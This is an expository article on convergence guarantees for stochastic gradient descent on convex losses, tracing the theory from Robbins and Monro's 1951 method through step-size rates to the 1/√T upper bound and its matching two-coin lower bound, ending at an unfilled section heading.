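# Convergence Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Convex Losses, and What They Say about Generalisation

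## The problem: minimising average loss from samples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an algorithm for fitting a model's parameters to data. A loss function scores how badly the model with parameters w does on one example, and the aim is to find a w with low average loss. Ordinary gradient descent computes the slope of the average loss over the whole dataset before each step, which takes too much computation when there are millions of examples. SGD uses one example at a time, moving w a short way downhill on that example's loss. Robbins and Monro published the ancestor of the method in 1951, and Ward (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent*, describes it as the de facto algorithm for training neural networks. Neural network losses are not convex, but most of the sharp theory concerns convex losses, which are bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global one.

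"Low on average" can mean two things. Suppose some unknown distribution produces examples z, such as photographs with their labels. The *population risk* of w is its expected loss on a fresh example,

P(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)],

and w* stands for the parameters that minimise it. Nobody can compute P, because nobody knows the distribution. What the learner has is a training set of n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ, and hence the *empirical risk*, the average loss on those draws:

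Pₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ).

The parameters ŵ with the lowest empirical risk are the *empirical risk minimiser* (ERM), which statisticians also call the M-estimator.

Nearly all the theorems bound the *excess risk*, P(w) − P(w*). Chewi (2026) points out in *Lectures on Optimization* that P may have several minimisers, so it makes more sense to ask how close w comes in risk than how close it comes to any particular w*. The *generalisation gap*, P(w) − Pₙ(w), is a different quantity. Parameters chosen before seeing any data have an expected gap of zero, but their excess risk can still be very large.

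### One pass and repeated passes

The SGD update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) g(t), with g(t) = ∇ℓ(w(t); z_t),

where η(t) is the step size, or learning rate, and z_t is the example in use at step t. Where the loss has a kink and so no single slope, any slope between those on either side will do. Some theorems confine w to a bounded set, and the algorithm then moves each new w back to the nearest point of that set.

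Which of the two risks does this update reduce? It depends on where z_t comes from. Suppose first that z_t is a new example. The current parameters w(t) depend only on the starting point and the earlier examples, and z_t is independent of all of those. So one can hold w(t) fixed, average over z_t, and get

E[g(t) | w(t)] = ∇P(w(t)).

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives the measure theory that this line requires, but the main idea is independence. Each step is on average a gradient step on the population risk, even though we cannot evaluate that function.

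Now suppose the algorithm has been through the training set once and starts again. The parameters already depend on z₁, so the two are no longer independent. If the algorithm draws an example uniformly at random from the n it has stored, the expected gradient is (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(w; zᵢ), which is ∇Pₙ(w). The update formula is the same as before, but the steps now move towards ŵ. Bottou's *Online Learning and Stochastic Approximations* covers both cases with a single analysis. Its convergence theorem applies to P when examples are drawn from the true distribution, and to Pₙ when they are drawn uniformly from the training set.

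In practice people mostly shuffle the training set and go through it in order. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, note that such a run can be regarded as minimising either risk, but only until the examples run out, after which their analysis no longer applies. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, distinguish three ways of carrying on. The algorithm can repeat the first random order in every epoch (pass through the data), reshuffle before each epoch, or draw with replacement from the start. Drawing with replacement keeps the draws independent throughout, but from the first step on, given the training set, the stochastic gradients are unbiased estimates of the empirical risk's gradient.

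*One-pass* SGD can take at most n steps of one example each, and its convergence theorems apply directly to the expected loss on new data. *Multi-pass* SGD can run for any number of steps, but its convergence theorems apply to the training loss. Showing that the point it reaches also does well on new examples requires a separate argument.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give the usual bookkeeping for this. They split the distance between the risk of the parameters an algorithm returns, w_out, and the risk of the best conceivable prediction rule into three parts:

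- *approximation error*, P(w*) minus the risk of the best rule of any kind, which is the price of the chosen family of models;
- *estimation error*, P(ŵ) − P(w*), the price of having n examples instead of the distribution;
- *optimisation error*, P(w_out) − P(ŵ), the price of not having minimised the training loss exactly.

Convergence theorems do not address the approximation error. The other two errors, estimation and optimisation, add up to the excess risk. Bottou and Bousquet argue that there is little sense in minimising Pₙ to great accuracy, since it only approximates P. The optimisation error can even be negative, because ŵ does not minimise P and an algorithm that stops short of ŵ may reach a point where P is lower. A one-pass guarantee bounds the sum of the two errors directly, without using ŵ.

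### The shape of the loss

Without some assumption about the loss, there is not much to prove. Chewi cites a lower bound for functions on the d-dimensional unit cube that change by at most G per unit of distance, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. To get within ε of the minimum from function values alone, a deterministic algorithm needs in the worst case about (G/2ε)^d evaluations. With G = 1, ε = 0.05 and ten dimensions, that is ten billion. Similar bounds hold when the algorithm may use gradients or randomness. Convexity is what gets round this, since the slope of a convex function at one point constrains the function everywhere. Four properties recur:

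- A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. The absolute loss |w − z| is convex, as are the logistic and squared losses below.
- It is *G-Lipschitz* if its slope never exceeds G in size. The absolute loss is 1-Lipschitz.
- It is *L-smooth* if its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨x, w⟩)) for features x and a label y of ±1, is smooth with L = ‖x‖²/4. The absolute loss is not smooth, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at z.
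- It is *μ-strongly convex* if it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature μ. The squared loss ½(w − z)² has curvature exactly 1, so L = μ = 1.

The ratio κ = L/μ is the *condition number*, and a large κ means that the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The logistic loss flattens out far from the origin, so it is not strongly convex on the whole space for any μ. The slope of the squared loss, w − z, grows without limit, so that loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded set. With more than one parameter, the squared loss on a single example, ½(⟨x, w⟩ − y)², is flat in every direction perpendicular to x and therefore not strongly convex, but the average over examples can still be.

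### What a rate means

A rate of 1/√T means that the expected excess risk after T steps is at most C/√T, where the constant C depends on quantities such as the loss's Lipschitz constant G and the diameter D of the parameter set. The expectation averages over the random draw of examples, so an unlucky run can do worse. Reducing this upper bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps at a rate of 1/√T, and ten times as many at 1/T. For one pass over n examples with a convex G-Lipschitz loss, Chewi derives a bound proportional to GD/√n, which becomes proportional to G²/(μn) if the loss is also μ-strongly convex.

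The faster rate can give a weaker guarantee when n is small. For example, if G = D = 1 and μ = 0.001, then, ignoring constant factors, G²/(μn) is smaller than GD/√n only when n exceeds one million.

Convergence rates are stated for a class of problems, as a bound that holds for all of them. This is called a *worst-case* rate. Chewi notes that it makes no sense to ask how fast an algorithm can solve one particular problem, because the algorithm "output w*" solves it at once and fails on everything else. A method is *minimax optimal* if no other method has a worst-case guarantee that is better by more than a constant factor.

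A worst-case rate can be much slower than the rate on any one member of the class. Suppose the loss is the absolute loss with w between −1 and 1, and z is the toss of a biased coin, 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The best w is the value of the more likely side, and the ERM picks the majority side in the sample. If heads has probability 0.6, the majority of 10,000 tosses is practically never wrong, and the chance of error falls exponentially as n grows. If heads has probability 0.505, the majority of 10,000 tosses is wrong about 16% of the time, and each mistake adds 0.02 of excess risk, for an average of about 0.003. For every n, a coin with a bias of about 1/√n gives a similar chance of error, so the worst-case expected excess risk of the ERM falls only like 1/√n, although it falls exponentially for any fixed biased coin.

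The alternative is to fix the problem and let n grow. On a regular problem (smooth, with positive curvature at w*), the excess risk of the ERM approaches σ²/n, where σ² depends on the problem. This kind of guarantee is more demanding because the constant has to be right for each problem. Frostig, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *Competing with the Empirical Risk Minimizer in a Single Pass*, aim for a one-pass algorithm that does as well as the ERM "on every problem", including constant factors.

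### An example: estimating a mean

The smallest interesting case is to estimate the mean m of a distribution with variance 1 from n = 10,000 draws, using the loss ½(w − z)². Here P(w) = ½(w − m)² + ½. The minimiser is w* = m, the leftover ½ is noise that no choice of w removes, and the excess risk is ½(w − m)². The gradient on one example is w − z, so the SGD update is a weighted average of the old value and the new example:

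w(t+1) = (1 − η(t)) w(t) + η(t) z_t.

With η(t) = 1/t, the first step has size 1 and removes any dependence on the starting point. Each later step updates a running average with the new example, so w(n+1) is exactly the sample mean, which is also the ERM for this loss. The sample mean has variance 1/n, so the expected excess risk is 1/(2n) = 0.00005. Yu, in *Stochastic Gradient*, states the same result as an expected risk of (1 + 1/t) times the minimum, which is ½ here. A second pass gives no further improvement, because the gradients of randomly drawn training examples now average to w minus the sample mean, which is already zero at w(n+1).

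Now keep the step fixed at η = 0.1. Subtracting m from both sides of the update gives

w(t+1) − m = (1 − η)(w(t) − m) + η(z_t − m).

Square this and take expectations. The cross term vanishes, because z_t is independent of w(t) and z_t − m has mean zero. Writing e(t) for the expected squared error E[(w(t) − m)²], what remains is

e(t+1) = (1 − η)² e(t) + η².

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. They balance when e = η²/(1 − (1 − η)²) = η/(2 − η), which for η = 0.1 is 1/19, or about 0.053. The excess risk is half of that, about 0.026, which is more than 500 times what the 1/t steps achieve on the same data. The starting error shrinks by 19% at every step, so after fifty steps less than 0.003% of it is left, and the other 9,950 examples bring essentially no improvement. The last iterate is about as accurate as a plain average of 19 examples, because the weight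 on each past example is multiplied by 0.9 at each step.

SGD with a fixed step generally keeps moving even at w*, because the gradient on a single example is usually nonzero there although the population gradient is zero. The iterates then wander in a neighbourhood of w* that Ward calls the "region of confusion". For smooth and strongly convex objectives, Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal prove that the expected excess risk under a constant step is at most ηLM/(2μ) in the limit, where M bounds the variance of the gradient noise. They state this for a general objective, which may be either the population or the empirical risk. In the mean example, L, M and μ are all 1 and the bound is 0.05, about double the true value.

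A smaller constant step lowers the floor, but the algorithm takes proportionally longer to reach it. Shrinking the step over time can remove the floor, and Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal get a 1/t rate from steps proportional to 1/t if the constant of proportionality is large enough. But the step can also shrink too fast. With η(t) = 1/(t+1)² in the mean example, the product of the factors 1 − η(t) tends to ½, so on average the estimate never gets more than halfway from its starting point to m.

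## Robbins and Monro's method and its limits, 1951 to the 1970s

With constant steps, the iterates keep fluctuating around w*, and with steps that shrink too fast, they can stop before reaching it. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) gave the first conditions that rule out both problems. They were studying experiments rather than fitting models to stored data. An experimenter sets a level w, such as a dose, and observes a response Y(w) that varies from trial to trial. The average response M(w) increases with w, but the experimenter does not know its form and must find the level w* at which M(w*) equals a chosen value α.

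A naive plan, which the notes *Stochastic Approximation Algorithms (Including Stochastic Gradient Descent)* (2007) describe for contrast, is to take many readings at one level, average them, and only then try another level. Robbins and Monro moved after every single reading y(t):

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t)(y(t) − α).

A reading above the target lowers the level, and a reading below it raises the level.

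Their main application was to estimate a quantile. Suppose each test subject has a hidden tolerance z and responds when the dose w is at least z. The experimenter wants the dose to which 90% of subjects respond, but sees only whether each subject responds (y = 1) or not (y = 0). M(w) is the share of subjects whose tolerance is at most w, and α = 0.9. After a response the dose goes down by 0.1η(t), and after a non-response it goes up by 0.9η(t). At the right dose the two moves cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The method needs no formula for the distribution of tolerances.

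This is SGD on a convex loss. In one dimension, an increasing function is the slope of a convex one, so M(w) − α is the slope of a convex function P, which is minimised at the root w*. In the quantile problem, the loss on one subject is α(z − w) if the dose was too low and (1 − α)(w − z) if it was high enough. The slope of this loss is −α in the first case and 1 − α in the second, which is y − α in both.

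### The proof

Write b(t) for the expected squared error E[(w(t) − w*)²]. Squaring the update and taking expectations gives

b(t+1) = b(t) − 2η(t)d(t) + η(t)²v(t),

where d(t) = E[(w(t) − w*)(M(w(t)) − α)] measures the average pull towards the root and v(t) = E[(y(t) − α)²] measures the size of the readings. The pull is never negative, because M lies below α to the left of w* and above α to the right. Robbins and Monro also assumed that no reading ever exceeds a constant B in size, so v(t) is at most (B + |α|)².

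If Σ η(t)² is finite, the last term can add only a finite amount of error over the whole run. The squared error cannot go below zero, so the total that the pull removes, 2 Σ η(t)d(t), must be finite too. Hence b(t) converges to a limit. That limit could still be positive, which the second half of the proof rules out.

Since the readings are bounded, w(t) can be no further from w* than

A(t) = |w(1) − w*| + (B + |α|)(η(1) + … + η(t−1)).

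Within that distance, the ratio of M(w) − α to w − w* is at least K/A(t) for some constant K > 0, provided that M is nondecreasing and has positive slope at w*. (Far from the root M may flatten out, but it stays a fixed amount away from α, and dividing this by the largest possible distance gives the bound.) So d(t) is at least K b(t)/A(t). Now add the second condition in the form in which Robbins and Monro stated it:

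Σ η(t) / (η(1) + … + η(t−1)) = ∞.

If b(t) stayed above some positive number, Σ η(t)d(t) would be infinite. But the sum is finite by the first half of the proof, so b(t) tends to zero.

Textbooks give the second condition as Σ η(t) = ∞, the form Dvoretzky (1956) used in *On Stochastic Approximation*. This is equivalent to Robbins and Monro's condition, although they noted only that theirs implies it. To prove the converse, let S(t) be the sum of the first t steps and suppose that S(t) grows without limit. From step N + 1 up to a later step T, the terms η(t)/S(t−1) add up to at least (S(T) − S(N))/S(T), which approaches 1 as T grows. The terms after any step N therefore add up to at least 1, so the series Σ η(t)/S(t−1) diverges, as Robbins and Monro required.

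Steps of 1/t and 1/t^0.75 satisfy both conditions. Steps of 1/t² fail because their sum is finite. Constant steps and steps of 1/√t fail because the sum of their squares is infinite, so the 1951 theorem does not cover the larger steps that later convex theory relies on.

The theorem also requires bounded readings, which rules out Gaussian noise. M must then be bounded too, which rules out the squared loss on the whole line and hence the example of estimating a mean. Robbins and Monro wrote that they did not know whether bounded variance would be enough. They did not claim that the procedure had "any optimum properties", and they gave no rate of convergence.

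### Weaker assumptions, 1952 to 1971

Monro, Robbins's doctoral student, was more interested in finding the maximum of an unknown function than in finding roots. According to Lai and Yuan (2021), in *Stochastic Approximation*, he was working on a scheme for this when he rejoined the Navy for the Korean War. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1952) published one first, in *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function*. It takes two noisy readings of the function, at w(t) + δ(t) and w(t) − δ(t), and divides their difference by 2δ(t) to estimate the slope. A smaller δ(t) makes the estimate less biased but noisier, because the noise is also divided by 2δ(t). So δ(t) has to shrink to zero slowly enough for Σ (η(t)/δ(t))² to stay finite. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of w(t) being more than any given distance from the maximum tends to zero.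 SGD in machine learning can skip the differences, since the loss has a known formula and its gradient at one example takes a single evaluation.

In 1954 Blum proved that the Robbins–Monro iterates converge with probability one, meaning that almost every run converges to w*. Convergence in mean square instead concerns the squared distance from w* at each time, averaged over runs. Blum also let M grow linearly and required only that the noise have bounded variance. Dvoretzky proved both kinds of convergence under the same assumptions, which answered the question that Robbins and Monro had left open.

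Without the limit on growth, the iterates can diverge even when there is no noise. Dvoretzky's example is M(w) = w|w|, with steps 1/t and a start at 3. The iterates are 3, −6, 12, −36, 288, and so on, ever further from the root at 0. M is the gradient of the convex function |w|³/3, but it grows so fast that the early steps overshoot, and the step sizes shrink too slowly to compensate.

Robbins and Siegmund packaged the argument in 1971 in a lemma that proofs still use. Let V(t) be a nonnegative random quantity, such as the squared distance to w*, and suppose that given the past its expected next value is at most

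(1 + a(t)) V(t) + β(t) − γ(t),

where a(t), β(t) and γ(t) are nonnegative and the sums of a(t) and β(t) are finite. Then with probability one V(t) converges and Σ γ(t) is finite. As Lai and Yuan show, in the Robbins–Monro scheme a(t) and β(t) are proportional to η(t)², and γ(t) is 2η(t) times the pull. This is the first half of the 1951 proof, now applied to each run instead of to the average over runs.

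The lemma also applies without a unique root. The textbook chapter *Open-Loop Control* uses it for convex losses whose gradients grow at most linearly and whose average grows without limit as the norm of w increases. Under the two step-size conditions, P(w(t)) converges to the minimum of P with probability one, even if many w attain it. Neither this result nor any other theorem mentioned so far, except one by Dvoretzky described below, shows how long convergence takes.

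### An early learning machine

Widrow and Hoff built Adaline (short for "adaptive linear"), a machine that learned to classify patterns, and described it in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (1960). An operator entered a pattern on a 4 × 4 array of toggle switches, each worth +1 or −1, and the machine formed a weighted sum of these sixteen inputs and one constant input. The operator compared the sum with the desired output and changed all seventeen weights by the same amount, 1/17 of the error, each in the direction that reduced it. This brought the error on that pattern to zero before the operator entered the next one.

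In present notation the rule is

w(t+1) = w(t) + η (y(t) − ⟨x(t), w(t)⟩) x(t),

which is SGD on the squared loss ½(⟨x, w⟩ − y)². Engineers know it as the least-mean-squares (LMS) rule. With seventeen inputs of size 1, η = 1/17 is precisely the step that fits the current example exactly. Widrow and Hoff trained the machine in two ways: by repeating a few clean patterns over and over, or by showing a stream of noisy patterns on what they already called a "one-pass" basis.

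Widrow and Hoff used a constant step, so neither the 1951 theorem nor its successors applied, and the weights kept fluctuating on noisy patterns. They measured the resulting increase in error relative to the error of the best possible weights, and called it the misadjustment. Their rule of thumb was that the number of training patterns should be several times the number of bits in a pattern.

### The rate with steps c/t

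Statisticians also wanted to know how fast the method converges and which steps give the best rate. In *On a Stochastic Approximation Method* (1954), Chung found the order of magnitude of the errors and proved that, after scaling, their distribution approaches a normal distribution. If M lies between two straight lines of positive slope and the step is c/t, the variance of w(t) falls like 1/t. For bounded M, Chung used larger steps and got a slower rate. In *Two Approximations to the Robbins-Monro Process* (1956), Hodges and Lehmann showed that steps c/t give the same limiting normal distribution when M is bounded, as it is in dose-response problems. Their proof does not bound the variance itself, which very rare, very large errors could inflate. Sacks in 1958 and Fabian in 1968 proved asymptotic normality under more general conditions, including for many parameters at once.

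A quadratic shows where the constant comes from. Let P(w) = ½h(w − w*)², with curvature h, and let each gradient reading carry independent noise of variance s². With steps c/t the expected squared error e(t) obeys

e(t+1) = (1 − ch/t)² e(t) + c²s²/t².

Try e(t) ≈ A/t. The left side is then about A/t − A/t², and the right side is about A/t − 2chA/t² + c²s²/t². Matching the 1/t² terms gives A(2ch − 1) = c²s², so

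t · e(t) → c²s²/(2ch − 1).

This limit is valid only if 2ch exceeds 1. Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero shows that it is smallest at c = 1/h, where it equals s²/h². In the mean example h and s are both 1, so the best step is 1/t, which reproduces the sample mean.

If 2ch is below 1, the product of the factors (1 − ch/t)² over t steps leaves a fraction of the starting error proportional to t^(−2ch). Noise from the early steps decays at the same rate and outweighs the later noise, so the total error falls only like t^(−2ch). At 2ch = 1, the error is proportional to (log t)/t. Hodges and Lehmann worked out all three regimes.

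They also computed the exact error for small t, which separates into noise and what remains of the starting error:

t · e(t+1) = (s²/h²) × (noise factor) + e(1) × (starting factor).

| c as a multiple of 1/h | Noise factor, t = 30 | Noise factor in the limit | Starting factor, t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | infinite | 5.65 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | infinite | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
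| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 0 |

In the limit, a c three times the best value gives the same error as one 40% too small, and any c at or below half the best value loses the 1/t rate altogether. Hodges and Lehmann therefore preferred to err on the large side. After only thirty steps with c = 0.4/h, however, the noise factor is 1.08, close to the best, although its limit is infinite.

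Very large c has its own danger, because the first steps are then enormous. With c = 10.5/h the first five factors 1 − ch/t are −9.5, −4.25, −2.5, −1.625 and −1.1, so the starting error grows about 180-fold before it begins to fall. Dvoretzky's paper contains a remedy, and with it a rate for finite t. Suppose the ratio of M(w) − α to w − w* lies between μ and L, the noise variance is at most s², and the starting point is within R of the root. If R is not too large compared with the noise, the steps

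η(t) = 1/(μt + s²/(μR²))

guarantee an expected squared error of at most s²/(μ²(t−1) + s²/R²) at every t. For any other sequence of steps, some problem in the class violates this bound. The added constant in the denominator keeps the early steps small when the starting point is already good. But the experimenter must know μ, s and R.

### Guessing the curvature wrong

On a quadratic with many parameters, the c/t formula holds separately along each principal direction, with that direction's own curvature and noise, but the same c applies to all of them. This c must exceed 1/(2μ), where μ is now the smallest curvature, or the flattest direction converges too slowly. The best value for the flattest direction, c = 1/μ, is κ times the best value for the steepest, where κ is the condition number. With that choice, the squared error along the steepest direction is κ²/(2κ − 1) times the smallest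 possible, or about 50 times for a condition number of 100.

*Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* (Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues, 2009) gives a bound of the same form for general strongly convex functions. If c exceeds 1/(2μ) and M² bounds the expected squared length of the stochastic gradient, the expected squared distance to w* after t steps is at most 1/t times the larger of c²M²/(2cμ − 1) and the initial squared distance. Nemirovski and colleagues then examine the effect of overestimating μ.

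Their example is f(x) = x²/10 on the interval from −1 to 1, with no noise. The curvature is 0.2, so the best step is 5/t, which lands on the minimum in one move. Suppose the user believes the curvature is 1 and takes steps 1/t. Then each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/(5t), and starting from x(1) = 1,

x(t) = (1 − 1/5)(1 − 1/10) ⋯ (1 − 1/(5(t−1))) ≈ t^(−1/5)/Γ(0.8),

where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(0.8) is about 1.164. After a billion steps x is still about 0.0136. Nemirovski and colleagues print "greater than 0.015", which is slightly too high; their own lower bound, 0.8 t^(−1/5), gives 0.0127. The correction does not affect the lesson. Getting x down to 0.001 would take about 470 trillion steps. In terms of function value the picture is less dramatic, since f has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.00002, but every further tenfold reduction takes about 316 times as many steps.

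When the function is not strongly convex, there may be no good c. For f(x) = x⁴, again without noise, Nemirovski and colleagues prove that steps of size c/t shrink x no faster than 1/√(log t). With c = 1 and a start at 1/6, their bound implies that x is still above 0.036 after a billion steps. For both cases, they propose taking larger steps, of order 1/√t, and averaging the iterates.

Statisticians in the 1970s tried instead to learn the curvature along the way. In the steps 1/(b·t), b is the guessed curvature, and Lai and Robbins studied in 1979 what happens when b changes as data come in. If b settles at a value below 2h, the limiting variance is s²/h² divided by r(2 − r), with r = b/h, which is the earlier formula in another form. Estimating h is difficult because readings clustered near w*, which are best for locating the root, contain little information about the slope there. Lai and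 Robbins proved in 1981 that a suitably truncated least-squares estimate of the slope still converges to h, so the scheme does as well in the limit as if h had been known.

With many parameters, the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives at w* takes the place of 1/h, and *Open-Loop Control* proves that no other fixed matrix gives a smaller limiting covariance. For a model with a million parameters, that matrix has a trillion entries, and it depends on w*, which is unknown. Later methods reached the same limiting covariance by averaging the iterates, without estimating the matrix.

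## The 1/√T guarantee and its matching lower bound, 1983 to 2012

The theory that grew out of Robbins and Monro's paper describes what happens on a fixed problem as the number of steps goes to infinity, and its best rates depend on curvature at w*. In *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983), Nemirovski and Yudin instead fixed a class of convex problems and a number of steps T, and asked what error the best possible method can guarantee on the worst problem in the class. For convex losses with bounded gradients, this error is of order 1/√T, and SGD attains that rate.

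### Counting noisy gradients

Proving a lower bound for every possible method requires a definition of "method" and a measure of its work. According to *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010), Nemirovski and Yudin saw that convex optimisation fits poorly into the usual Turing-machine model of computing, so they counted queries instead. The method submits a point w to a black box, called an *oracle*, which returns some information about the function at that point. The method uses all the answers so far to choose the next point, and after T queries it must name a solution.

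When queried at a point w, a *stochastic first-order oracle* returns a random number whose mean is P(w) and a random vector g whose mean is a gradient of P at w. The vector must also satisfy E‖g‖² ≤ G², which limits its average squared length but allows it to be very long occasionally. In learning, the learner answers each query by drawing a fresh example z and computing the loss ℓ(w; z) and its gradient.

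The *minimax error* after T queries is the smallest expected excess risk that any method can guarantee over the whole class. Chewi points out that this definition doesn't limit computation between queries, so an optimal method could in principle be too slow to use. SGD is optimal here and needs very little computation per query.

### The upper bound

Suppose that the parameter set is closed and convex and that the starting point w(1) is at most D away from w*. SGD takes T steps of constant size η. Moving back to the nearest point of the set after a step cannot increase the distance to w*, because w* is in the set. Therefore

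‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − ηg(t) − w*‖² = ‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η⟨g(t), w(t) − w*⟩ + η²‖g(t)‖².

Now take expectations and write a(t) for E‖w(t) − w*‖². Since z_t is independent of w(t), the vector g(t) averages to a gradient of P at w(t). A convex function lies above its tangents, which means that ⟨∇P(w), w − w*⟩ is at least P(w) − P(w*). So

2η E[P(w(t)) − P(w*)] ≤ a(t) − a(t+1) + η²G².

Add these inequalities for t = 1 to T. On the right, all the a(t) cancel except a(1), which is at most D², and −a(T+1), which is at most zero. Dividing by 2ηT gives

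(1/T) Σ E[P(w(t)) − P(w*)] ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Let w̄ be the average of w(1), …, w(T). By convexity P(w̄) is at most the average of the P(w(t)), so the same bound holds for w̄. The first term on the right falls as η grows and the second rises. They are equal at η = D/(G√T), where each is DG/(2√T), and hence

E[P(w̄)] − P(w*) ≤ DG/√T.

Each step taken at a point with high risk brings w closer to w* on average, apart from a small noise term. Since w has only a distance D to cover, it cannot spend many steps at high risk. The theorem is about the average of the iterates. The last iterate can reach the same rate, but only with step sizes designed for a known T (Kornowski and Shamir, 2026, *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*).

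The proof never compares gradients at two different points, so it does not need smoothness, and the loss may have kinks. It uses only lengths and inner products, so the number of parameters does not appear explicitly in the bound, though D and G often grow with it.

With DG = 1 the bound is 0.01 after 10,000 examples and 0.001 after a million. How useful the bound is depends on the problem. Logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 has G = 1, and the parameters w = 0 have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If w* has length 100, the bound after 10,000 examples is 1, which is larger than the loss at w = 0. It drops below 0.69 only after about 21,000 examples.

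The guarantee can be nearly exact even on an easy problem. Consider again the absolute loss on a biased coin, with w between −1 and 1, z = ±1 and heads at probability 0.6. Starting from w = 0, SGD with T = 10,000 and η = 0.01 moves up by 0.01 after each head and down by 0.01 after each tail. It reaches the best value, w = 1, after about 500 tosses and then fluctuates just below it. The average iterate has an expected excess risk of about 0.009, and the bound is 0.01. SGD does much worse than the ERM, which almost always picks w = 1 here, because SGD's step size is set for the worst case. More than half of SGD's error comes from the first 500 tosses, and averaging only the second half of the run would reduce the error to about 0.004. Nemirovski and colleagues prove that, in general, dropping the first half changes the guarantee only by a constant factor.

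### Why the bound applies to new data

The theorem bounds the excess of P itself, so no further argument about generalisation is necessary. A second version of the proof, in Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, isolates the place where independence matters. Suppose that every example's loss is convex with gradients of length at most G, and let D be the diameter of the set. Then for any sequence of examples whatsoever, even one that an adversary picks, and for any fixed u in the set,

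(1/T) Σ ℓ(w(t); z_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ ℓ(u; z_t) + DG/√T.

The left side is the average loss on each example just before SGD trains on it. The argument so far uses no probability. Now let the examples be independent draws and set u = w*. Since SGD computes w(t) before using z_t, the expected value of ℓ(w(t); z_t) is the expected population risk of w(t), and the bound on P follows. On a second pass the inequality still holds, but the last step fails because w(t) already depends on z_t.

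Avetisyan and colleagues use the same approach to show that, with probability at least 1 − β, the excess risk of w̄ is at most (DG/√T)(1 + √(2 log(1/β))). For β = 0.01 the second factor is about 4, so with DG = 1 and 10,000 examples, at least 99% of runs end with an excess risk below about 0.04.

The usual argument for the ERM is less direct. It shows that the empirical risk is close to the population risk at every w in the set at once, which requires a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters, d. Nemirovski and colleagues compared the two estimates. To reach excess risk ε, the one-pass method needs on the order of D²G²/ε² examples, whereas the estimate for the ERM has an extra factor of order d log(DG/ε). This factor is partly a weakness of the proof, but on some convex problems the ERM does need more examples than SGD.

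### Two coins

To show that no method can improve on 1/√T, it is enough to find two problems that require different answers and that no method can reliably distinguish using T examples. Let the two problems be coins that land heads with probability ½ + δ and ½ − δ, and suppose the method does not know which coin it has. With the first coin, P(w) = 1 − 2δw, so the best w is 1 and the excess risk of any w is 2δ(1 − w). With the second coin, the best w is −1 and the excess risk is 2δ(1 + w).

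Returning an intermediate w has the same expected excess risk as returning 1 with probability (1 + w)/2 and −1 otherwise. A wrong choice has excess risk 4δ, so the expected excess risk of any method is 4δ times its probability of choosing the wrong coin.

In T tosses the number of heads has a standard deviation of about √T/2, and the bias shifts its mean by δT, up for one coin and down for the other. If δ is much smaller than 1/√T, the shift is small compared with the noise, and a method can do little better than guess. If δ is much larger, a method can identify the coin from the tosses. The hardest case is δ of order 1/√T, where a method errs with constant probability and each error adds about 1/√T to its excess loss.

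To make this exact, Agarwal and colleagues bound the statistical distance between the two sequences of tosses. For δ up to ¼, their calculation implies that for one of the two coins, the method picks the wrong coin with probability at least ½(1 − δ√(8T)). They print this bound without the factor ½, which cannot be right, because after one toss of a nearly fair coin, picking the coin that favours the side that came up is wrong about half the time, not almost always. The correction changes only the constants. Setting δ = 1/√(32T) makes the probability ¼, so the expected excess risk on one of the coins is at least δ, or about 0.18/√T. SGD started at w = 0 has D = G = 1 on this problem, so its guarantee is 1/√T, less than six times the lower bound.

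The gap is even smaller at concrete values. For 10,000 tosses and δ = 0.005, majority voting is the best possible test, and its excess risk is about 0.003, as computed earlier. No method can guarantee less than that on this pair of coins, and SGD guarantees at most 0.01.

Several possible escapes from this bound fail:

- *More information per example.* Avetisyan and colleagues caution that lower bounds for an oracle do not in general bind a procedure that can inspect each sampled loss function as a whole. This one does, because the toss z determines the whole loss. Second derivatives do not help either, and the bound applies to the ERM as much as to SGD.
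- *Smoother losses.* For w between −1 and 1, the loss |w − z| equals 1 − zw. It is a straight line on the whole set, so no smoothness assumption excludes it.
- *Milder noise.* Coin tosses are bounded and have every moment. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that assumptions on higher moments cannot improve the rate.
- *An average case instead of a worst case.* The argument still holds if a fair toss decides which of the two coins is in play. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) proves average-case bounds that match the classical worst-case ones for a broad family of oracles.

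Heavier-tailed noise slows the rate. If the gradients have finite moments only up to some order b between 1 and 2, Nemirovski and Yudin's lower bound on the error is of order T^(−(b−1)/b). For b = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples.

### Dimension and the choice of norm

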